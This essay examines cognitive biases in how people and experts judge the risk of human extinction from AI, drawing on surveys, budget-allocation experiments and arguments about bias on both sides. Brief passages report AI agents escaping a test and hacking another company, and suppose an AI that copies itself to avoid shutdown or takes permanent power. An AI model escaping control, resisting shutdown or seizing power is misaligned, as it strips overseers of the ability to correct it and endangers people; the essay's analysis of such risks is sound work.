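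In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how probable the death of everyone on Earth this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20% among those who went straight to this question, and 9.5% among those who had first answered it about a city of one million people. The comparison evidently helped people notice how large an extinction would be, which suggests that people can respond to scale but may need something to compare it with.

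Scope insensitivity affects how much people think an outcome matters, so it gives no reason to think that their estimates of the probability of extinction are too high or too low.

### Whether people see extinction as uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the wars was much bigger, because only the war that kills everyone destroys humanity's whole future.

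Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of this question to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in the expected order then chose which step was worse, from 0% to 80% or from 80% to 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Other groups received altered versions of the question.

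| Version of the question | British adults who found extinction uniquely bad | US adults who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| Participants read a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

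All the differences from the unaltered version were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the US, which narrowly missed significance. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long term. People focused less on deaths when the victims were zebras or when nobody died at once.

The majority's answer to the unaltered question is not a mistake in itself. Going from 0% to 80% means four times as many deaths as going from 80% to 100%, so anyone who counts only deaths should find it worse. The 77% figure does not show that people had been confused before, either. Participants in that group also learned that humanity would certainly recover from the smaller catastrophe and that its future would be free of war, crime and depression. It is reasonable to mind losing such a future more than losing an uncertain one.

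The reminder is better evidence of neglect, since it contained little that people couldn't have worked out themselves. Reminding participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and would have none if everyone died, doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Some may have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. But a hint would not explain why people who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

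Schubert and colleagues also asked people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the unaltered question, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. People who work on the problem may therefore agree with their audience about the probability of extinction and still disagree about how much it matters.

Counting deaths can also hide the danger of an AI takeover that most people survive. If an AI killed 10% of people and permanently took all power from the rest, someone counting deaths would judge this far less bad than a plague that killed 80%. Bostrom's classification ranks the takeover as worse, because humanity could recover from the plague.

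### Availability, dread and novelty

Nobody remembers a human extinction, so people who judge by what comes to mind are likely to find one improbable. Yudkowsky's chapter on cognitive biases supports this with research on flood insurance. Many people who live on flood plains decline to buy it even at heavily subsidised prices, apparently because they can't imagine a flood worse than those they have seen. In another study the chapter describes, people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease actually killed about 16 times as many. Later studies have largely confirmed such misjudgements about causes of death, but psychologists disagree about how much of the error comes from ease of recall.

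However, the public's stated estimates of extinction risk are not especially low. Americans in two of the surveys by Coleman and colleagues gave a median of 5% for the next hundred years, and Chinese participants gave 15% for this century. The experts in the XPT gave 6%. But in an older survey that asked when humanity would die out, only 3.1% of respondents chose a date within 100 years. It is therefore hard to separate any effect of having no memory of an extinction from the effect of how the question was asked.

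Recent events can also distort judgement because they come to mind easily, an effect known as availability bias. A Financial Times column that El Cronista published in Spanish in September 2026 advised readers to pause when talk of p(doom) grows louder and ask whether the danger has grown too. It added that the bias could also lead readers to dismiss a recent episode in which AI agents escaped from a test and hacked another company, because the agents had not hacked the readers' own inboxes.

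Dread and novelty more clearly raise perceived risk. Since the late 1970s, psychologists in many countries have found that people rate a danger as greater when it is unfamiliar and when they feel unable to control it. The column lists "fright factors" from a review by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, including potential for catastrophe, poor understanding, novelty and delayed harm, all of which apply to AI. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people "tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones", and gave the example that people fear flying more than driving, although driving is more dangerous.

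Researchers can tell that fear of flying is exaggerated because they have counted the deaths on roads and in aircraft, but they have no such record for extinction from AI. Some fright factors are also good reasons for concern. A technology that nobody can control or understand is more dangerous, other things being equal, and one that could kill everyone deserves more caution than one that could not. The factors cause a bias only when people count them twice, for instance by judging a disaster more likely because it would be terrible.

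Liking something can also make it seem less risky, an example of the affect heuristic. In an experiment that Yudkowsky recounts, people who read that nuclear power had large benefits rated its risks as lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Someone who finds a chatbot useful may similarly conclude that advanced AI is safe. The column describes the opposite error, in which irritation at the hum of a new data centre next door raises a person's p(doom).

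### Optimism and the illusion of control

Optimism bias is the tendency to think that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to other people. Researchers have found it for risks such as cancer, divorce and car accidents, and several meta-analyses support it. Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because when a small group runs most of the risk of a disease, the majority are right to call their own risk below average.

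Optimism bias doesn't transfer easily to extinction, because everyone dies and nobody can be safer than their neighbours. But AI developers can compare themselves with one another. Andrew Critch, who listed optimism bias among well-replicated effects, worried that developers would think their own system safer than their rivals', or would accept that it might harm some people but not that it could kill the developers themselves. If every company believes it is more careful than the others, each has a reason to try to reach superintelligence first.

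In another study by Schubert and colleagues, participants who were more optimistic about humanity's future thought extinction would be worse (a correlation of 0.32), presumably because they believed humanity had more to lose.

The illusion of control is the belief that one has more influence over an outcome than one does. In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer sold lottery tickets to office workers. She let some choose their ticket and handed one to each of the others. When later asked how much they would sell their tickets for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Critch cited a 1996 meta-analysis of 53 experiments as evidence that the illusion is real.

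Later experiments have cast doubt on the effect that Langer demonstrated. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021), Klusowski, Small and Simmons reported 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found little evidence that being able to choose makes people feel more likely to succeed. People may still overestimate their control in other situations, such as when they have practised a task or seen early successes. But it would be wrong to assume that AI developers are overconfident merely because they make the decisions.

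The belief that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI is an illusion of control only if they couldn't, and whether they could is an engineering question. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers. It would have more trouble with one that had copied itself elsewhere or that hospitals and power grids depended on. People who aren't worried because they expect to be able to switch the system off should be able to explain who would do it, how they would know that they needed to, and what would stop the system from interfering.

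A sense of control may help explain why some people who work with AI are calmer than the public. They routinely start and stop these systems, and may feel safer for it, like drivers who feel safer at the wheel than on a plane. Their greater knowledge of how the systems behave might also explain their calm, though many people who know just as much are alarmed. Researchers could test the effect of control by giving randomly chosen participants a working off switch in a harmless simulation, then asking all participants about the risk from advanced AI.

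### Belief without alarm

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults whether various predictions about AI would come true "at some point in the future". Of these adults, 20% thought it very likely that AI would destroy humanity and 34% thought it somewhat likely (53% in total, due to rounding). People who took this belief literally might be expected to talk about it a great deal.

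Other answers suggest that many respondents did not take the prediction that AI would destroy humanity literally. Only 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6% thought AI would probably destroy humanity but did not expect its effect to be mostly negative. Similarly, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for people to control, so at least 24% thought both were likely. The results show no "not sure" option for these predictions, so people without an opinion may have chosen "somewhat likely" because it seemed a safe answer.

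The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a later poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken in late May and early June 2026. In it, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. The headline overstates their indifference, because someone can care about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first.

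Many Americans are concerned about AI, but extinction is not what worries them most. Pew Research Center (2026) found in late June that 52% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. In another survey, YouGov found that 41% were at least somewhat concerned that some technology would end the human race, but 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy.

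Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, attributed the lack of alarm to the affect heuristic. He imagined a new kind of nuclear power that gave the world cheap energy but had a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and thought most people would refuse it. Evan Hubinger gave a similar probability of AI killing everyone over a much shorter period, yet development continued. Wiggins suggested that the word "nuclear" makes people think of bombs and meltdowns, whereas most people know AI as something that makes life a little easier. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used a chatbot found it helpful, which fits this explanation.

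Nobody appears to have run his comparison as an experiment, and people might treat the two cases differently for other reasons. Everyone accepts the 10% risk from his imaginary reactor as a fact, but the 10% for AI is one researcher's opinion, which other experts reject. A fair test would describe both technologies in the same words and present both estimates as one expert's opinion that other experts dispute.

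Coleman and colleagues looked for other explanations and found that Americans did not think the problem was hopeless. In one survey, 92% said humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. Respondents thought governments could do the most and ordinary individuals the least, which may explain why a person can be worried and still do nothing.

Answers also depended on whether people had to choose between priorities. In the same survey, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. When another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Respondents could agree with the statement without explicitly placing health care lower, which they had to do to rank extinction first.

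People in the first survey put the chance of extinction at 5%, but said it would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be the top priority (both figures are medians). Changing these numbers did not change people's priorities, though it should have if the numbers determined them. Participants who had first thought about a city of one million set a much lower threshold, but were no more willing to move resources from other issues to preventing extinction. In a further experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply an event's probability by the size of its consequences. This lowered their median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%, which the researchers had not expected, but left their priorities unchanged.

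These results suggest that people don't base their priorities on their probability estimates, but that doesn't mean the priorities are wrong. How much to spend on preventing extinction depends on both how probable it is and how much each extra dollar would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks governments know how to treat diseases but not how to prevent extinction can reasonably put health care first. Some people also think society owes more to those who are suffering now than to those who might live later. The surveys asked about extinction from any cause, so the results could be different for AI in particular.

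Vivid harm may change opinion faster than probabilities do. Wiggins expected that a long power cut or a major data breach caused by AI could transform how people see the risk. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the poll for The Argument, feared that voters would treat AI as important only after a crisis. If so, concern will depend on which accident happens first, even though a frightening accident may provide little evidence about the chance of extinction.

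### Dividing money among several dangers

Even people who take extinction seriously and know the probabilities may spend money on the wrong dangers. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested this in experiments with 2,072 Americans who passed a check on their attention and understanding. Participants played the director of an organisation that works to prevent extinction. They divided an imaginary $100 million between efforts to prevent three unnamed disasters, with the goal of minimising the chance that any of them would happen.

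For most problems, benefits add up. A charity that cures 100 people of one disease and 50 of another has cured 150. But humanity has to survive every extinction risk, so the probabilities of surviving them multiply if the risks are independent. If the chance of surviving one danger is 4% and the chance of surviving another is 40%, the chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Suppose an organisation can either raise the 4% to 9% or raise the 40% to 80%. The first option is better because it raises the chance of surviving both to 3.6%, compared with 3.2% for the second. The first multiplies the overall chance by 2.25, while the second only doubles it. Yet the second looks far better because it adds 40 percentage points instead of five.

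#### The best way to divide the budget

Two numbers describe each danger in the experiment. The baseline survival probability, *s*, is the chance of surviving the danger if nobody spends anything on it. Its addressability, *a*, is how much that chance would rise if the whole budget went to it. If a danger receives a share *v* of the budget, the chance of surviving it becomes *s* + *av*. The overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each of the three dangers.

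A little extra money spent on a danger raises the probability of surviving it, *s*, by an amount proportional to *a*. The product rises by the same proportion as *s*, so the money does most good where *s*/*a* is lowest. The director should start with that danger. As *s* increases, the ratio rises until it equals the next lowest, and the director should then split the money between the two dangers so that their ratios stay equal. A danger whose ratio is still higher when the money runs out should get nothing.

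The table applies this rule to three invented dangers.

| Danger | Baseline survival | Gain from the whole budget | Ratio | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40 points | 0.5 | $65 million |
| B | 40% | 50 points | 0.8 | $35 million |
| C | 60% | 30 points | 2.0 | Nothing |

The best division raises the overall chance of survival from 4.8% to 15.9%. An even split raises it only to 13.2%. Spending everything on B, where money buys the most percentage points, raises it to 10.8%.

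#### What people did

Each participant in the first experiment solved six problems from a set of 120. On average, participants spread the money too evenly across the three dangers. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 when one danger gets all the money and about 1.10 when all three get equal shares. The best divisions had an average entropy of 0.83, while the participants' divisions averaged 1.03, close to an even split.

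People also gave too little to the disasters that were most likely to happen. In a simple model that Elga and colleagues fitted to the answers, addressability (how much good the money would do) had about 80% of the influence it should have had, while baseline survival (the existing chance of survival) had only about 27%. Participants seem to have treated addressability and baseline survival as separate considerations instead of combining them in a ratio. They do not appear to have added the probabilities instead of multiplying them, because then they would have put all their money on the most addressable danger.

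The second experiment tested whether clearer wording would help. The original problems described how much the money would reduce the chance of each disaster. One new group of 797 people instead read how much it would increase the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which spared them most of the arithmetic.

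Neither version improved the answers. Elga and colleagues reported no significant difference between the three versions, but some of their tests could not have found one because they compared average shares, and three shares that add up to 100% always average a third. A test that allowed for this also found no significant difference. The correlation between people's answers and the best ones was 0.74 in the first experiment and 0.52 in both new versions, so the rewording may have made the answers worse. The multiplying numbers also confused people. Of those who saw them, 59% failed the check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

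Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers a few complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the total risk. The label would be 8.4 percentage points for the even split in the table above and 11.1 for the best division, so decision-makers could compare the two without multiplying anything. This seems likely to work, but the researchers did not test it, and someone has to calculate the labels first.

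#### What the experiments cannot show about AI

The experiments don't show whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk from AI, because none of the disasters involved AI and participants received the probabilities instead of estimating them. The participants were members of the public, so officials or professional risk analysts might do better. Elga and colleagues assumed that each extra dollar does as much good as the last, which they accept is unrealistic. In practice the easiest improvements usually come first, which favours spreading money more evenly than their rule does.

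The dangers also had to be independent. But AI might cause other disasters, for example by helping someone design a virus, in which case better protection against pandemics would also reduce the risk from AI. A budget that treated the two risks as separate would be wrong even if the director followed the rule perfectly.

How much the mistake matters depends on how large the risks are. In the experiment, baseline survival could be as low as 1%. Suppose instead that a person puts the risk of extinction this century at 10% from AI and 1 in 30 from pandemics. The pandemic figure is Toby Ord's, cited by Broad and Metz, and strictly covers any existential catastrophe. Cutting the AI risk by one percentage point would raise the overall chance of survival by 0.97 points, and cutting the pandemic risk by one point would raise it by 0.90. These gains are nearly equal, so buying the most percentage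 points of risk reduction per dollar would work well.

For someone who puts the risk from AI at 90%, the same cut in AI risk would still add 0.97 points, but the cut in pandemic risk would add only 0.10. That person should be willing to pay nearly ten times as much for a one-point cut in AI risk as for the same cut in pandemic risk. People with a very high p(doom) would therefore lose the most by spreading money evenly.

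## Whether bias explains belief in the danger or doubt about it

When Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, some commentators responded by suggesting that people like them believe this because of an unusual community, an inflated sense of genius, and money. People who share the fear explain their critics' doubt in much the same way, citing salaries, pride and a reluctance to sound strange. Most of these explanations are accusations of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one wants to reach.

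### The case against people who fear extinction

Talented programmers can already expect good pay, interesting work and respect, but work on extinction risk also offers them the chance to decide whether humanity has a future. Anyone who wants to matter that much has a motive to think the danger is real. The belief may also be comforting. Matthew Billet, a psychologist who studies beliefs about the end of the world, told DW that people can tolerate distressing threats if they think they have a personal role in the apocalypse and expect a utopia afterwards. But people can find a belief comforting without having adopted it for that reason.

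People may also take their numbers from a group they admire. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* (2026) describes a "very, very strange niche community" of AI researchers, some of whom put the probability of extinction below 10% and others above 50%. The column compares this with venture capital, where investors back ten extravagant plans in the hope that one will work. A newcomer whose colleagues say 10% or 20% may never consider one in a million. The usual notation also discourages very small estimates. Writers express the number of possible future lives in powers of ten but the probability of extinction as a percentage, and hardly anyone would write a percentage with 30 zeros after the decimal point. Still, following well-informed colleagues is often sensible, and it misleads only if they were copying one another.

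Other critics see belief in the danger as religious. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims* suggests that religious stories have distorted judgements about AI without people noticing, and that they led Toby Ord to exaggerate its danger compared with that of climate change. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that nearly a third of 1,409 Americans surveyed by Billet and colleagues thought the world would end in their lifetime. Few of them can have reached this view by studying AI, so some people probably already expect doom when they first consider the subject.

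The same research also shows where the comparison with religion fails. Respondents who thought divine forces controlled the apocalypse were less likely to support preventing global threats. Those who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action. AI researchers who warn of extinction blame people and demand prevention, so they have little in common with believers who leave the end to God. Resembling prophecy also doesn't make a warning false, since people have likened climate warnings to prophecy too.

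The commercial explanation was the most prominent in autumn 2026. In October the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He wrote that technology companies promote a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the danger confirms their genius. He was dismayed that journalists had hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. Marcus argued that a decade of such warnings had made the leading companies richer, because investors responded by giving them billions more. He added that the people giving the warnings had raised perhaps close to a billion dollars. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by desire, and that for some people the warnings might be at least partly marketing.

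This explanation does not fit Coxon well, since he resigned and accused his employers of gambling with people's lives. He also wrote that executives often tone down their fears in public to sound sensible. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Dario Amodei later called for slower progress. International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could...* reports that his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him. Companies that only wanted to look powerful could do so without inviting limits on their business. However, an agreed slowdown might also protect the companies already in the lead, so the executives' support does not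 prove they are sincere.

Marcus's point about investment is about the effect of the warnings, which may differ from their purpose, and he accepts that many of the people giving them are sincere. The warnings are also older than the companies. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Ball mentions, came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded.

### The case against people who doubt it

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues at length against the doubters. Many AI researchers have careers, reputations and stock options that depend on unobstructed development, and he compares them to tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm their products did. He also cites a suggestion that superintelligence threatens people's sense of their own worth, which gives them a reason to reject the idea even if it is true. He says other doubters have met only weak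 versions of the argument, or have found a flaw in one route to disaster and assumed that this rules out the rest.

Doubt may also come from normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual despite evidence that it will not. Véliz suspects something similar in technology executives, who may think their fortunes and bunkers protect them more than they do.

Sounding strange can also damage a person's reputation. Yampolskiy collected words that critics have used about people who worry about AI, including "paranoid", "fearmongers" and "technopanic". Academics hoping for promotion have good reason to avoid such labels, and some members of the public may leave AI off a list of dangers for fear of looking silly. The pressure depends on a person's peers, and in a laboratory where colleagues compare p(doom) figures, it may be embarrassing to answer zero.

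Some people dismiss the danger because it reminds them of a film, and others because of who is giving the warning. A Talking Points Memo column observed that left-leaning critics of AI had responded to Coxon reflexively, saying that the industry was just trying to scare people. The column expressed the same distrust of the industry, but said that this answer suited the critics' assumptions too well.

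One weakness in Yampolskiy's case is his comparison of doubt about AI risk with denial of climate change. Climate scientists can measure warming, but he concedes that the evidence about superintelligence is weaker because nobody can test a system that does not exist. *AI Risk Skepticism*, a later survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), sorts doubts by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which treats them as mistakes from the start.

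The two sides even share an argument about expertise. Yampolskiy argues against calm developers that knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert on its dangers, just as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. Marcus argues against alarmed developers that this knowledge does not make them experts on war or on how the world works.

### The argument both sides use

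Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument, because it attacks a belief through its origin. Applied to other people's opinions, it has two steps:

1. Some cause would lead these people to hold their belief whether or not it was true.
2. The fact that they hold it is therefore no evidence that it is true.

*When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* gives the example of a virus that makes its hosts believe that sunlight is extremely dangerous. Someone who learns they have the virus and has no other grounds for the belief should give up the belief, but should not conclude that sunlight is safe.

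A simple calculation shows how much such an argument should change a reader's estimate. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to the claim that advanced AI would kill everyone, then hears an expert endorse it. If the expert had a 90% chance of endorsing the claim if it were true and a 30% chance if it were false, the endorsement triples the odds, and the reader's estimate should rise to 25%. Now suppose that half of such experts would endorse the claim regardless, because all their friends do. The two chances become 95% and 65%, and the estimate should rise only to 14%. If every such expert would endorse it regardless, the endorsement is no evidence either way and the estimate should stay at 10%, so bias of this kind can't justify going below the starting point.

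Debunking an expert's belief as a product of bias also does not address the expert's reasons for it. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and anyone can ask to see the plan, whatever Hubinger's motives were for saying so. Similarly, Marcus complains that nobody has explained how an AI would kill literally everyone, and answering that complaint requires an explanation rather than speculation about Marcus.

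Bias can still affect which reasons a reader hears. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, relays the example of a juror who discounts an expert witness because a lawyer picked the witness to help one side, even though the witness may be honest. If more people have spent their careers looking for arguments that AI is dangerous than for arguments that it is safe, the list of arguments for danger may be longer partly because more people were looking for them.

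### When a charge of bias is convincing

People can easily think of a bias to explain almost any opinion. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) gives the example of colonising the Moon, which people might favour because they grew up on science fiction or oppose because they dislike technology. The main causes that people cite in the dispute about AI can also lead someone either to believe in the danger or to doubt it.

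| Possible cause | How it could increase worry | How it could increase doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Warnings may attract investors or donors | Warnings may bring costly regulation |
| Peers | Colleagues share the fear | Colleagues find the fear embarrassing |
| Self-image | Saving humanity makes a person's work important | Superintelligence would make human talent less special |
| Fiction | Films make a hostile AI easy to imagine | The danger sounds like a film |
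| General outlook | The world is bound to end soon | Life will go on as usual |

Deciding whether bias explains belief or doubt requires evidence about particular people. Ballantyne, a philosopher, examines several ways of showing that an opponent is biased. One tempting way would let anyone dismiss everyone who disagrees with them, including people who know far more than they do. Someone using it assumes that they are right and that their opponent is as clever and well informed as they are, then concludes that only bias can explain the disagreement.

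A better approach is to identify something that tends to distort such judgements, show that it applies to this person, and check that nothing offsets it. Suppose Aksel's father insists that Aksel played best at a school music contest. Their relationship is a good reason to discount his opinion, but a weaker one if he is also a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. Hubinger resembles the father in that his job exists only because people think AI could be dangerous. But he also studies these systems for a living, which most of his critics do not. Some of Coxon's opponents called him a Democratic operative, and Marcus, who rejects Coxon's forecast, objected that they had no real evidence for this.

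People are poor judges of their own bias. They tend to look for it by examining their thoughts, where it rarely shows, but judge other people by what they do. Ballantyne cites research on this "bias blind spot", along with a study in which 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average. So when someone on either side of the AI risk debate says they have looked for bias in themselves and found none, that is little reason to think they are unbiased.

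The mere possibility of bias proves little. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction about language, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. An AI researcher might be equally troubled to notice that p(doom) varies from one laboratory to the next. Vavova argues that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken, where that reason doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it.

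Vavova illustrates this with an imaginary experiment. You read some data on pet therapy and find them convincing. Then the experimenters tell you that they used hidden images to make half the participants misread the data, but not which half you were in. You now have a 50% chance of having misread them, and should be less confident. The experimenters can imagine that somebody has tricked them too, but they have no evidence of it, so they needn't worry.

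A critic who says that worried researchers might simply want to feel important has raised only a possibility. The charge would become serious if, for example, a study followed people over several years and found that their estimates of extinction risk rose after they took jobs in AI safety but not after they learned more about AI. A similar study could test whether estimates fall when people receive shares in an AI company.

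### Selection among the tournament's experts

Slate Star Codex accepts charges of bias that someone can quantify, and the XPT provides some data for trying to do so. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The movement looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider AI one of the world's most important problems. People who agree are more likely to make a career of studying the risk, and so to count as experts on it. This can tilt a panel towards worry even if every member reasons well, just as a survey of theologians would overstate how many educated people believe in God.

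The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Selection could produce a gap that large in an extreme case, where everyone who had attended a meetup gave a higher estimate than everyone who had not, and the non-attenders' answers followed the same pattern in both groups. Only 14% of non-attenders would then exceed the experts' median, while 45% would exceed the superforecasters' median. The tournament's answers varied so widely that these two medians could easily differ by a factor of eight.

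Selection could therefore explain the entire gap in principle, but attending a meetup cannot divide people so neatly, and the 42% covers experts on all the tournament's risks, not just AI. Comparing attenders with non-attenders within each group would be a much better test.

The estimates for nuclear war suggest that loyalty to the movement's views is not the whole explanation. Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over a century at about 0.1%. The tournament's nuclear experts gave 0.55% for extinction alone, and the superforecasters gave 0.074%. The experts' figure was about seven times the superforecasters', almost the same ratio as for AI, although Ord considers nuclear war a far smaller danger than AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear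 weapons and biological risks. Either a general readiness to expect disaster or a habit of avoiding very small percentages would produce this pattern.

Participants also selected themselves by staying or dropping out. According to a reader of the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and that the most worried participants were also more prone to anxiety in general. These traits might explain why the most and least worried people largely agreed on 45 shorter-range questions but not on extinction. The idea is still a guess, and the reader suggested giving participants a personality test to check it.

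The superforecasters were also selected, in their case for accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years, a period in which most things stay roughly as they are. People who expect continuity may do better on such questions. If so, the superforecasters could be well suited to ordinary forecasting but too slow to accept that something unprecedented might happen.

### Profession, knowledge and worldview

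Field's survey of AI experts provides some direct data on how profession relates to opinion. The table shows average agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
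| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers stand out on the first two statements, as expected of people who chose to work on the problem, but they made up only about 9% of the sample, and most came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. If money caused doubt, people in industry should be more dismissive than academics. They were slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated, but less inclined to think that people can always turn AI off or that safety work wastes time. The industry group was also small, and only about one in ten of the people Field invited replied, so these differences give the financial explanation little support. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the 25 people from academia and the 64 from elsewhere did not differ significantly on any measure, including their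 estimates of the risk.

Field also tested what the experts knew and found that 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the standard argument that an AI would seek power. The more familiar people were with it, the less they tended to think the risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that doubt may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

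That correlation is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and the causation could easily run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The most concerned participants also knew slightly less about practical machine learning. A sceptic who used that finding to argue that fear comes from not understanding how AI works would also be inferring a cause from a correlation. The texts that Field had participants read hardly changed their opinions, which is some evidence that they disagree for reasons beyond missing information.

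Whether experts see AI as a tool or an agent is closely connected with whether they believe in the danger or doubt it. But that view may be a summary of their conclusions about AI, in which case it can't have biased those conclusions.

### How much to discount testimony

Readers who discount only one side can change their estimate a lot without learning anything about AI. Suppose the reader again starts at 10% and hears from a worried expert and an equally credible doubter. The two opinions cancel out, and the estimate stays at 10%. If the reader decides that half of worried experts would worry regardless, but trusts the doubter completely, the estimate falls to 5%. If the reader makes that assumption about doubters instead, it rises to 19%. If the reader makes it about both, the estimate returns to 10%.

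There is no good evidence that either side is more biased, so the best starting point is to treat them equally. The data show that selection probably affected both groups in the XPT, but they provide almost no evidence about motives.

How much to discount a person's judgement should depend on what they are talking about. Even Marcus regards Coxon as a good witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but Coxon has no comparable experience of how a conflict between people and machines would end. Precise probabilities should be discounted most, whether they come from Hubinger or from someone who says the risk is practically zero, because neither has a record of predicting such events.

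Testimony that goes against a person's interests deserves more weight. A safety researcher who concluded that the danger was small would be arguing against the need for their own job, and an investor who called for strict limits on AI would be putting their own money at risk. For this reason, Coxon's resignation carries more weight than a warning from a chief executive whose company is still building the technology.

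The number of people who hold a view can be weaker evidence for it than it seems, because people who work together and read the same books do not form their opinions independently. If ten researchers all took their 10% estimate of extinction risk from one respected colleague, their estimates should count as one opinion. The same is true of ten critics who all took the idea that the warnings are a "marketing stunt" from the same column.

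## Checks that one person can apply

Someone who suspects that their estimate of extinction risk is biased can test the estimate, but they won't learn much by examining their motives. Psychologists, philosophers and forecasters have proposed many such tests, and the seven below need little more than time and a sheet of paper. Experiments on other topics support some of them. Nobody can yet show that any of them makes an estimate of extinction risk more accurate, because nobody knows the correct figure.

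### Answering in several formats

The simplest check is to answer the same question in different forms. A person writes down the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as a percentage and, a few days later, writes it as 1 in N without looking at the first answer. They can also estimate the chance that AI doesn't cause extinction by 2100; the two chances should add up to 100%. If they estimate the chance of extinction by 2050 as well, it can't be higher than the chance by 2100.

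In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used an argument with six premises to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and arrived at about 5%. To check whether framing affected his estimate, he rewrote the argument with three premises, then rewrote both versions to argue that humanity would be fine. He again got about 5% for catastrophe and 95% for safety. Carlsmith found the exercise somewhat helpful but doubted that it removed much bias, because he was used to thinking in six premises. He had also tried to keep his answers consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that framing didn't affect them.

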